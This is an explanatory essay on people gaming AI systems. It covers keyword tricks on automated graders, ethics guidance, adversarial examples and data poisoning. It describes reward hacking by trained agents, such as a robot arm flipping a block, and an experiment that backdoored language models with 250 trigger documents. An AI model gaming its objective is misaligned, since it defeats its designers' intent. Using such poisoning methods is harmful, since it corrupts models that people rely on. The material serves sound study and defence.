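# Gaming AI systems: exploiting learned behaviour to get responses the deployer did not intend

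## What does it mean to game an AI system?

People game an AI system when they work out how it responds to its inputs and use that knowledge to get a result its deployer (the person or organisation that put the system to use and set its purpose) did not intend. They usually don't alter the system itself. The practice is older than computers. Taxpayers arrange their accounts around the tax code, and pupils study what examiners look for as well as the subject. People can now also game software that scores, ranks and answers them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) named gaming alongside hacking as a risk in its 2016 and 2017 ethics drafts, but did not define the word.

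A school case from 2020 shows the basic pattern. Lazare Simmons, a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles, received 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online schooling platform. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark came back in less than a second, so his mother realised that software had given it. Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, tried different answers until she found a form that worked: two full sentences, followed by a string of every keyword that might apply. Her son then scored 100% on every assignment and, as she put it in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Other pupils copied the question into the answer box and got full marks, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents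 learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. More than 20,000 American schools were using the platform at the time.

The marker that the press called an AI may have simply followed a rule written by a programmer. Edgenuity's website described a rule that gives an answer 100% if it contains at least one keyword and zero if it contains none. That rule doesn't explain the boy's mark of 50 unless the homework had more than one question. The case is good evidence that pupils gamed an automated marker, but weaker evidence that they gamed one that had learned how to mark.

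### Trained models and proxies

A trained model is a formula that a computer has fitted to examples. Its makers collect cases with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts the formula until its outputs come close to those answers. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a model for marking short written answers, built from 26,571 responses by 910 students that trained people had rated from 1 to 5. Such a model can then mark answers that no person has read. Anything that tended to accompany high ratings in the examples may now earn a high mark, whether or not it was the reason for the rating. Length is a familiar example. Some earlier marking systems gave higher marks to pupils who repeated whole paragraphs, although padding mostly did not raise marks in Walsh and Ivan's system. A model's learned behaviour is the regular ways of responding that come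 from training and that nobody wrote down as rules.

A deployer usually cannot directly observe the quality it wants to know about. A school cannot observe understanding directly, and a bank cannot observe next year's repayments, so each has to use a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for that quality. In their law review article *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call the quality the "key characteristic" and argue that every selection by merit, risk or need has to estimate it. Even a breath test for drivers measures alcohol, which is a very close but imperfect substitute for impairment.

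Two other legal scholars, Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, locate proxies at three points in a trained system. They use an imaginary model that advises on parole:

- The data stand in for the facts about the prisoner. A clerk may have mistyped the number of arrests, and "good behaviour" may mean a count of infractions or one guard's opinion.
- The model's output stands in for this prisoner's true likelihood of rearrest, which the model estimates with a formula fitted to other people's histories.
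- Rearrest stands in for violent crime, which is what the parole decision is meant to turn on, because data on rearrest are easier to get.

The prisoner cannot influence the choice to predict rearrest. In most settings, decision subjects, the people whom a system scores, ranks or classifies, can affect only the input data, and since they can rarely falsify a database, they have to change the conduct it records. How much this helps them depends on how closely the proxy follows the real criterion. For an employer, a candidate's performance in a very similar job is a close proxy and hard to fake, while an interviewer's sense of the candidate's energy is a looser one.

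Human judges also rely on proxies, as Bambauer and Zarsky point out, but inconsistently. Two teachers may give the same essay different marks, and so may one teacher on different days. A model applies the same formula to everyone at any given time, so a trick that works for one pupil will probably work for the rest of the class. Anyone who can submit answers and see the marks can look for the pattern. Dana Simmons found one this way without seeing the code.

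### Three published accounts

Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, study companies that sell users help with the companies' own scoring and ranking systems. They define gaming as strategic attempts to manipulate the inputs to an algorithmic system, or one's interactions with it, "to try to secure a better outcome than intended by the system's design". A dating-app user who enters a false age to reach a different age bracket fits this definition. A user who becomes choosier about profiles, hoping the software treats choosiness as a sign of attractiveness, also fits it. The second user may be wrong about the software, since Tinder's ranking is largely opaque to outsiders, but the definition requires only an attempt.

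Cofone and Strandburg report that gaming, in the legal literature, commonly means intentionally altering the proxies an algorithm relies on. Bambauer and Zarsky add that the change must affect the algorithm's estimate without changing the key characteristic being estimated. They imagine a programme that estimates people's health from their food purchases and their Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker. Someone could game it by buying carrots they never eat and strapping the Fitbit to the dog while they watch television.

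Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, gives a third account in *Gaming the System*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*. Hill describes gaming as following the letter of the rules while thwarting their intention. In the column's example, a club's rules admit a certain set of applications, but the founders have a vaguer set in mind, the members they actually want. An unwanted applicant who understands the rules well enough can construct an application that satisfies them. Hill offers a "worrisome" hypothesis that no refinement of the rules will ever make the two sets match. The applicant in this model is an opportunist who may only be trying to get something done. Hill distinguishes this from crime and black-hat hacking (breaking into computers for harmful ends), where the perpetrator has malicious intent.

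The three accounts differ on intent, though none requires it to be bad. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as neutrally as game theorists use "game". For them, a knowing attempt to change the measurement is enough, and the motives can range from "parasitic" to "downright noble". Hill treats malice as a sign that something other than gaming is going on. If two traders hide white text on a web page to draw in a search engine, one to sell mediocre shoes and the other to defraud the buyers, only the first would count as gaming on Hill's account, even though both exploited the search engine in the same way. It seems better to leave motive out of the definition and consider it when judging the act. A further reason to do so is that online platforms routinely use the word to denigrate what their users do, as Sax and Wang observe, citing earlier work by Petre and colleagues. If bad intent were part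 of the meaning, a platform could make its users seem guilty of it just by choosing the label.

Definitions differ more sharply on whether gaming can involve breaking rules. Hill's gamer obeys the rules, but Bambauer and Zarsky also count cheating and outright rule-breaking, such as falsely stating income on a tax return. A paper on school tutoring software, also titled *Gaming the System*, is closer to Hill. It places gaming between mere compliance, where people adapt to what a system rewards, and illegal or openly rule-breaking acts such as stealing exam questions, though it concedes that the step from using a loophole to cheating can be small.

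A definition of gaming that requires users to follow the rules is hard to apply to a trained model, because the model has no rulebook. It has a learned pattern of responses, and terms of service and the law may also apply to its use. If "the rules" means whatever the system accepts, then a successful lie follows them. If it means the terms of service, then a deployer could forbid gaming in those terms, and the same behaviour would no longer count as gaming because it would break the rules.

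### A working definition

To game an AI system is to use knowledge of how it responds to get an outcome its deployer did not intend, through inputs or conduct the system is open to. This definition draws on each account and has four elements: knowledge of the response pattern, an open channel, an unintended outcome, and a gain or other purpose for the gamer.

Gaming a system requires knowing that a trick works on it. Suppose a pupil who has never heard of keyword marking writes a muddled answer that happens to contain the right words, and gets full marks. The marker has made a mistake, but the pupil has not gamed it. Bambauer and Zarsky exclude accidents and confusion for the same reason, and Hill excludes results that people reach naively. The knowledge can be slight. Pupils who paste the question into the answer box need to know only that this works, not why. The tests in *Enhancing Security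 and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) rest on a similar idea. The researchers simulated examinees who don't know the answer and submit words drawn at random from the question.

A pupil who steals the teacher's password and changes a mark has not gamed the marking system, because the pupil did not use an open channel. The pupil wanted the result and the school did not, but the theft did not exploit how the marker responds to answers, and it would have worked equally well on marks a teacher had entered by hand. Gaming uses an open channel, such as an answer box, a user profile, a purchase record or a message to a chatbot. Lying through such a channel can also be gaming. An applicant who invents an income because a lending model relies on an unchecked field has gamed the model and may also have committed fraud; on this point the definition follows Bambauer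 and Zarsky rather than Hill. Adversarial examples (inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) are close to this boundary and need a separate comparison.

Suppose a teacher sets a vocabulary drill and asks for a list of terms. A pupil who submits a list knows exactly what earns the marks, but has done what the teacher intended. Judging whether a response was unintended requires a view of the deployer's purpose, which deployers do not always state. The purpose of a history course is clear enough. It is less clear when a company sells its own users advice on how to rank higher, which Sax and Wang describe as gaming, because the company can hardly claim that it did not intend the higher rank.

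The last element excludes people who trigger a known weakness without intending to. A pupil who has heard that the word "feudalism" guarantees full marks may use it because the question is about feudalism, get everything else wrong and still score 100%. The purpose need not be to benefit the gamer. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of protests against an oil pipeline, when a rumour spread that the police were using Facebook to identify protesters. Bambauer and Zarsky count this as gaming by obfuscation, because the many false check-ins made the real ones useless as a signal. Sax and Wang's phrase about a "better outcome" fits this case poorly, because most participants had nothing at stake themselves.

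### Gaming and improvement

A student can also raise a history mark by studying history. If the person with the Fitbit had taken up regular exercise and eaten the carrots, both the health estimate and the person's health would have improved. Bambauer and Zarsky do not call this gaming, even if the score was the only reason for the change. Computer scientists make the same distinction using features, which a classifier receives as input, and a true label such as "qualified" or "unqualified", which it has to predict. In *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), a gaming agent changes its features but keeps the same true label, while an improving agent changes both.

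Credit scores show how hard it can be to tell gaming from improvement. Sax and Wang treat the paid reports that explain the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States, as a gaming service. Payment history makes up 35% of that score. A borrower who reads the report and starts paying bills on time has raised the score but may also have become a safer borrower, and to that extent this is improvement. Bambauer and Zarsky class home buyers who take out credit cards and pay them off as gamers, because they say this does not make the buyers more responsible. Whether that is true depends on what the buyers do after they get the loan, which cannot be determined from the score in advance. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes this problem in its model, where people can improve and game at once and the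 classifier observes only the feature values they report.

Deployers influence whether people game a system or improve. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) classifies a scoring rule as encouraging improvement if it raises people's true labels on average, compared with the population baseline, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. The paper shows that even a rule based only on symptoms of quality can encourage improvement, because people will change the underlying cause when that is easier than faking the symptom. A keyword marker could in principle get pupils to read the textbook chapter, if finding the keywords another way took more effort, but one Edgenuity user said that the keywords were online "nine times out of ten".

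Cofone and Strandburg raise the harder case of people whom the proxy underrates. A pupil may understand the French Revolution well but describe it in words that the marker does not reward. If she learns about the keywords and adds them, she gets the mark she deserves. Her knowledge has not changed, so under Bambauer and Zarsky's definition she has gamed the marker. Cofone and Strandburg regard such corrections as socially beneficial, and reserve the term "socially undesirable gaming" for behaviour that makes the proxy less informative. Under the working definition she has not gamed the marker, because the school intended a pupil who knows the subject to get a good mark. Her answer may still look much like a gamer's, and a school that looked only for the string of keywords would accuse both of them.

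### Specification gaming

AI researchers also use "gaming" for something AI systems do. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its examples come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for its results and training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead turned the red block upside down. In a boat-racing game, designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the trained program drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

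Both kinds of gaming depend on a gap between what someone measures and what they want, and Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot arm to a student who copies homework. But the robot arm exploited an objective that its designers had written, while a pupil who games a marker exploits the responses of a finished system, which may be working exactly as its training left it. Designers can deal with the Lego problem by specifying the reward better, for instance by also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face. A school can repair its marker too, but it has to expect pupils to notice the change and start testing again.

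## How has ethics guidance named gaming as a risk?

Some professional societies and regulators list gaming as a form of misuse that the public, or the makers of AI systems, should guard against, which calls for education and better design. Others cite it as a reason to tell people less about how a system reaches its decisions, though an organisation can hold both views.

### The IEEE's three editions

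IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of draft principles published for comment in December 2016, lists hacking, "gaming" and exploitation as risks of misuse under Principle 4, on education and awareness. More than a hundred specialists in technology, law, ethics and policy contributed to the document. The committee put "gaming" in quotation marks but did not explain the term or say who does the gaming or who loses by it. Its only example, unscrupulous manufacturers who take advantage of vulnerable users, illustrates exploitation.

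All three recommendations under Principle 4 concern education. The committee wanted ethics and security lessons that would alert society to misuse, and suggested Facebook and YouTube as ways to reach people without spreading a general fear of AI. It also wanted to educate law enforcement, and suggested that police officers could hold workshops on safe AI, as they have long given safety lectures in schools.

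Version 2, published in December 2017, kept the word and the emphasis on education, this time under Principle 5. It also described Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that repeated offensive messages from Twitter users, as "famously gamed". The example suggests the committee was thinking of ordinary users who exploit a system through its normal channels, rather than intruders.

Education works better against some of these risks than others. Lessons about misuse can protect people from an unscrupulous manufacturer because those who attend are the potential victims. With gaming, the deployer is often the one at risk, and the public includes the potential gamers. A workshop on how marking software that looks for keywords fails would help pupils fool it. The workshop might persuade some of them not to, but the software would still accept strings of keywords.

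The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* followed in 2019. Its Principle 7 requires the "creators" of AI systems to guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation. The first recommendation is that they know how people might misuse their systems and design those systems to minimise the opportunities. Public education is now the second recommendation. Compared with the 2016 draft, the committee wanted more credible experts to deliver it, and added governments and lawmakers to its intended audience.

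A duty to design against misuse addresses gaming better than education does, because a maker can look for tricks before pupils or borrowers find them. As worded, the principle is impossible to meet in full, since no maker can foresee every misuse of a trained model. It also applies only to creators, although the school or bank using the system may be the first to notice strange answers. The next principle, on competence, covers operators, who should know when to question a system and when to overrule it. A teacher who reads an answer the system gave full marks, finds only a list of terms and changes the mark would be following IEEE's recommendation.

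The First Edition's passage on misuse no longer contains the word "gaming". It lists "system manipulation" among the risks instead, and now describes Tay as "famously manipulated". The passage gives no reason for the change, but there is a possible clue in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, a collection of public comments on version 2. Emil Vlad, an engineer, asked the committee to replace a metaphor elsewhere in the draft, "evergreen in nature", with something literal, because English is not the first language of many readers. The same argument would favour "manipulation" over "gaming", though Vlad did not make it in his comment on the misuse page. There he asked for safety to be covered as well as security, because people can also misuse a system unintentionally. The First Edition refers to "deliberate or accidental" misuse, which may reflect that comment.

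Vlad also wanted AI systems to be as ethically neutral as a knife, with users bearing as much of the responsibility as possible. The committee instead asked creators to design against misuse.

The new wording made the risk broader and less exact. A thief who tampers with a driverless car's software manipulates it, but need not know anything about how the car responds to what it sees. In AI policy, "manipulation" also often refers to something an AI system does to people. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans certain systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour. "Gaming" was undefined, but it at least suggested people exploiting how a system responds.

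### A reason to disclose less

The IEEE's transparency principles make no exception for gaming and don't mention that a user might use an explanation to game the system. The 2016 draft said people should be able to trace and understand a system's decisions, and the First Edition said the basis of a decision should "always" be discoverable. Both say that users, accident investigators and courts need different levels of detail.

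De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, examined several objections to full transparency, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public and "gaming the system" when algorithms do. Cofone and Strandburg report that the literature usually assumes someone first discloses a model, and interested parties then detect its proxies and alter them until the model has lost much of its value. Dana Simmons showed with Edgenuity's marker that gaming can happen without disclosure.

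In 2017, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computer scientists, accepted gaming as a reason to restrict access to training data. Its American and European policy councils issued seven principles for algorithmic transparency and accountability. One principle, on data provenance, asks the builders of a system to keep a description of how they collected the training data. The councils thought public scrutiny of the data gave the best chance of correcting it, but that worries about privacy, trade secrets or malicious actors who might "game the system" could justify restricting access to "qualified and authorized individuals".

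Training data can help a gamer. Anyone who could read the rated answers behind Walsh and Ivan's marking model could look for what the high-scoring ones have in common. An explanation of a particular mark might help more and take less effort to use. The ACM's separate principle on explanation encourages institutions to explain both their procedures and their individual decisions, and it has no exception for gaming. A deployer who followed both principles could therefore restrict access to the training data and still give out the information most useful to a gamer.

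The phrase "malicious actors" also poorly describes many people who game systems. A borrower who opens credit cards to raise a credit score wants a mortgage and does not mean to harm the lender. If the exception covers only malice, it does not apply to this borrower, but if it covers anyone who might exploit the system, a deployer could use it to withhold information from nearly everyone.

Vendors have used a neighbouring exception, for trade secrets, to avoid review. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, described two American cases:

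- In New York City, defence experts waited years to see the source code of FST, a program for matching DNA from evidence to suspects. The first expert to review it found problems with the software's quality and undisclosed methods that discarded data of possible use to the defence.
- In Idaho, people who asked why their Medicaid benefits (public health cover for people on low incomes) had dropped first met claims of trade secrecy. Disclosures that the state later had to make revealed incorrect input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula.

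In Matthews's account, neither dispute was about gaming. But the 2017 statement listed both trade secrets and gaming as grounds for restricting access, so a vendor with faulty software could have cited either.

The ACM narrowed the exception five years later in its *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022). The statement still allowed developers to restrict access to "qualified individuals" when malicious actors might game a system, but added that such concerns must not justify limiting third-party scrutiny or excuse developers from acknowledging and repairing errors. It also encouraged developers to give outside testers access and to remove terms of service that discourage testers from publishing their results. The exception no longer includes the word "authorized", which matters if the company that owns a system would also decide whom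 to authorise. These changes match the complaints in Matthews's earlier article, though the statement does not give their source.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews also describe the danger more precisely in the 2022 statement, where they include the "gaming/manipulation of decision boundaries" in a list of reasons why systems are opaque. A decision boundary separates the inputs that get one result from those that get another, such as the income at which a lending model switches from refusing applicants to approving them. An applicant who knows this threshold, and not only that income matters, can claim just enough to pass it instead of guessing.

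### What the ICO asks of deployers

A bank that restricts access to qualified people must still decide what to tell someone it has refused a loan. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, considered that situation in guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance's *Benefits and risks* page lists gaming as one of four risks of giving explanations, alongside distrust, the exposure of commercially sensitive information and the disclosure of other people's personal data. The ICO compiled the list after consulting industry, so it shows what deployers were worried about.

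Under the heading "Gaming", the ICO warns that people may game or exploit a model if they know too much about the reasons for its decisions. It sees a stronger case for limiting what people learn, especially about the rationale for a particular decision, when the system is used to detect wrongdoing such as fraud. Even then, the organisation should give as much of the reasoning as it can. In other settings, the ICO expects relatively few problems and notes that an explanation will often help people "legitimately adjust their behaviour" to reach a result that both sides want.

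If a lender tells an applicant that the loan she requested is too large for her income, she can ask for a smaller one, which gives her a loan she can afford and the lender a safer borrower. But if an insurer tells claimants that its model flags any claim made within thirty days of buying a policy, fraudsters can avoid the flag by waiting until day thirty-one, even though their claims are no more honest.

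The ICO also advises organisations that deploy a model to start by assuming they will be as open as possible about their reasons, and to limit this only where necessary. They should consider the question in their first risk assessment of the model and record their justification for any restriction. The record may form part of a data protection impact assessment, which organisations must prepare before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. A bank that followed this advice could not answer every request for reasons with a general remark about gaming. The ACM's 2017 statement lists concerns that can justify secrecy, but that passage does not call for a written justification.

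Automated marking shows a weakness in the ICO's distinction. Marking systems are not used to detect wrongdoing, so they belong with the settings in which explanations carry few risks. But if a school told a pupil that her answer earned full marks because it contained the word "feudalism", her classmates could use the word to gain marks without knowing the history. A lender can explain a refusal more safely if its reasons concern income that it checks, because an applicant can improve that figure only by earning more or getting a false figure past the check. A system's purpose is therefore an imperfect guide to how much its explanations would help people game it. Deployers also need to know how easily people can change the system's proxies without changing what those proxies are meant to measure.

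The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act, so its advice on gaming may change.

### Hijacked search suggestions

*Bad actors gaming AI systems to distort results*, a short entry in Mozilla's AI database, warns of people who distort a system's output to win attention for a "venomous message". As an example, it quotes a claim that malicious users had "hijacked" Google's autocomplete search suggestions to display antisemitic, sexist and racist language.

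Google's description of autocomplete shows how gaming could work. The software looks for common queries that match what a person has begun to type. It also considers the person's language, location and past searches, and whether interest in a query is trending. A group that wanted a slogan to appear might therefore try to game autocomplete by repeatedly entering the slogan in the ordinary search box over a few days, so that it looked both common and newly popular.

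Mozilla's entry gives neither a date nor an incident, which makes the claim hard to check. It may refer to a well-known case from 2016. Jewish News' *Google removes ‘are Jews evil’ from search suggestions* reported that Google had acted within hours of hearing about the phrase, while "are Muslims bad" still appeared. A Google spokesperson said an algorithm generates the predictions from users' search activity and interests. An offensive question could therefore become a suggestion without any hijackers, if enough people type it because they believe it or because they have read about it and are curious.

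People who searched for those reasons would not have been gaming the system, even if the suggestions looked the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing who made the searches and whether they acted together, which Google could find out much more easily than outsiders. Describing this as "hijacked" also puts the blame on users, while Google's account leaves open why the company let popular prejudice become a suggestion.

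### Where gaming fits among attacks

Security specialists tend to classify hostile behaviour by type of attack. Matthews, for example, discussed the chatbot Tay under "malicious training" and referred readers to research on data poisoning, although the IEEE had called Tay "gamed". Several such lists have no heading for gaming, so where it fits depends on how broadly one reads the other headings.

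David Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the public sector, treats adversarial attacks and data poisoning as hazards to a system's safety. A pupil's string of keywords would fit under adversarial attacks if the term covers any input meant to mislead a model, but less well if it covers only small, deliberate alterations to a normal input. Leslie also warns of misdirected behaviour in reinforcement learning, but this is specification gaming, which can occur without a user.

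The AI Act turns a similar list into a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act generally treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so an AI system that marks students' work in a European school could fall under Article 15 once the duties for such systems begin to apply in December 2027.

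It is less clear whether Article 15 would protect that marker from the pupils it marks. A keyword string is an input designed to make the model err, and the model's tendency to reward keywords looks like a flaw. But the pupil is hardly an unauthorised third party, since the school has told her to submit an answer. A court could ask whether she had permission to exploit the marker, or only whether she had permission to use it. The article's separate robustness requirement may fit better, because it covers errors and faults that arise from a system's interaction with people, whether or not those people had permission.

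The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more detailed classification in 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It groups attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For models that predict or classify, the main types are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds attacks through prompts and the goal of getting around restrictions the model's owner has placed on its use. The classification has no separate category called gaming.

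Much gaming would nevertheless fit NIST's categories. A pupil who submits keywords to a trained marking system comes closest to evasion, because she changes the finished model's input, not its training. NIST also recognises attackers who can only send inputs and observe outputs, which is about as much access as Dana Simmons had. A chatbot user who persuades the model to ignore its restrictions would come under attacks through prompts. NIST describes integrity attacks more broadly, as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants, which is close to the working definition of gaming.

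Gaming is hardest to treat as a security problem when people change their conduct and the system records it correctly. In Bambauer and Zarsky's example, home buyers make real purchases and payments with their new credit cards. Their credit files are accurate, and the scoring model processes them as designed. A lender's security team could check every record for signs of an attack and find nothing wrong.

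## How does gaming differ from adversarial examples and data poisoning?

The two best-known attacks on trained models are adversarial examples, which mislead a finished model, and data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. Both overlap with gaming, so a single act can belong to more than one category.

### How an adversarial example works

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers recording the brightness of each colour at each point, and assigns a probability to each possible label. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To make an adversarial example, someone keeps those settings fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss.

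In the usual formulation, the attacker starts with a picture x whose correct label is y, and looks for the change d that makes the loss L as large as possible:

maximise L(x + d, y), with the size of d no greater than e

The bound e keeps the change small enough that y is still the correct label. Without this bound, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, and a model that answered "gibbon" would be right.

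Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed a quick way to find such a change. They calculated whether slightly raising each number in the picture would increase or decrease the loss, then moved every number by the same small amount in the direction that increased it. In their best-known example, the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed each number by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The picture still looked like the same panda to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

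A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. By that measure, the loss on the panda image rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, because the network assigned "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the large number of inputs. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, an attacker who moves every input by e in the most damaging direction shifts the total by e × m × n. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01, moving each input by only 0.007 shifts the total by 10.5. Random noise of the same size would do much less, because most of its effects would cancel out.

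This calculation requires access to the model's settings. An attacker without access may be able to use another model instead, since Goodfellow and colleagues report that the same altered picture often fools models with different designs or training data. Altered pictures can also still work when printed. OpenAI describes research in which a classifier labelled a washer as a safe when given a smartphone photo of a printed adversarial picture.

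Attackers outside the laboratory seldom need to make undetectable changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that could be attacked only with such a change, but found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers will put up with it. Spammers can write a message from scratch that gets through the filter, so they don't need an original to alter.

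Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define adversarial examples broadly, as any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. A string of keywords that gets an undeserved mark from a trained marking model would count. It would not count under the narrower definition that many researchers use, which requires a small change to an input the model had handled correctly. How much gaming overlaps with adversarial examples therefore depends partly on the definition.

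### How data poisoning works

Data poisoning changes what a model learns. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, give the example of a chess program that learns from recorded games. An attacker adds many recordings in which a player makes a weak move in a particular position and goes on to win. The program learns that the move is good, and any opponent who can steer a game to that position can then exploit the mistake. The developers will probably not notice as long as the program plays acceptably overall.

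Lavazza and Morasca contrast this with attacks that exploit a weakness a model already has. The chess attacker creates a weakness to exploit later. Researchers call such a weakness a backdoor if the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger.

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or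 parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much it raised the output's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, it had risen by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

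Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which poisoning persisted through extensive later training, but Souly and colleagues describe earlier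 findings as inconclusive. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, so a backdoor that made a model take a particular harmful action might need more documents. The result may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

An attacker may be able to poison a model without breaking into anything. Language models learn from the public web, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Developers also train models on people's judgements, often from paid crowd workers, of which answers are better. Kim and colleagues report that corrupting 1–5% of these judgements can meaningfully change a model's output.

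### Five points of comparison

The table compares gaming with adversarial examples and data poisoning. A model's "training standard" here means the answer that would be correct for a given input according to the model's training data.

| | Adversarial example | Data poisoning | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it happen? | After training, when the model receives an input | While someone collects data, or trains or retrains the model | Usually after training, in everyday use |
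| What does the person alter? | An input, while the correct answer stays the same | Training records, and through them the model | An input, the conduct it records, or only the choice of cases to submit |
| Does the model err by its own training standard? | Yes | Yes by the standard of the clean data, but it may have learned the corrupted records perfectly | Sometimes, but it may give exactly the answer its training favours |
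| What skill and access does it take? | Subtle changes take technical skill and access to the model or a similar one; crude changes may take neither | A way to get records into the training data; the records themselves can be simple | Usually ordinary access and a rough idea of what works |
| Was the person entitled to use the system? | Often not, although a customer can also submit one | Often entitled to contribute data, but not to corrupt the model with it | Usually |

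Skill and access do not clearly separate gaming from adversarial examples and data poisoning. Someone who crops a video of a boxing match needs no more expertise than Dana Simmons, who found the keyword pattern by trying different answers. Whether someone is entitled to use the system is a better guide to how the deployer can respond. A school has told its pupils to submit their homework, so it cannot block them the way a company can block a stranger who sends it altered images.

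### When the model makes no mistake

The most important difference is whether the model has made an error, because this affects what a defender can detect and correct. Anyone can see that the altered photograph shows a panda and record that the model was wrong. The developers can then add similar pictures to the training data with the correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that classifies handwritten digits, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

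The home buyers' credit files give developers no comparable mistake to correct. Suppose 95% of past borrowers with similar files repaid their loans, and the model gives each new buyer a 95% chance of repaying. The model has done what its developers trained it to do. A developer who wanted to add these files to the training data as mistakes would not know how to label them, since the buyers may well repay. If more of them default than the model predicted, the lender will learn that something has changed only after lending the money.

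In other systems, even waiting would not help. A marking model might learn from the ratings of teachers who tend to give long answers higher marks than they deserve. If a pupil pads her answer, the model gives it a high mark, and so would the teachers. The model's loss on her answer is therefore close to zero, even though the padding is no evidence of what she knows. Retraining on more of these teachers' ratings would only make the model reward padding more reliably.

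Lavazza and Morasca use a formula from software engineering, E, S ⊢ R. It means that if the environment behaves as described in E, and the machine meets its specification S, then the people who commissioned the machine get what they require, R. E consists of facts that are assumed to hold whatever the machine does. For a school, one such fact might be that pupils who use the right historical terms usually understand the history. This stops being true once pupils know that a machine rewards those terms, because the machine's presence changes how they write. The machine still meets S, but the school no longer gets R.

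Some gaming does involve an error. If a marking model learned from teachers who would have failed a bare list of keywords, it makes a mistake when it gives the list full marks. A developer could correct that mistake in much the same way as the one about the panda. Gilmer and colleagues assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They add that their framework may be missing something important about a system's security if the attacker has an easier way to succeed without one. This caveat applies to the home buyers, who can succeed more easily without causing a labelling error.

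### Choosing cases and planting evidence

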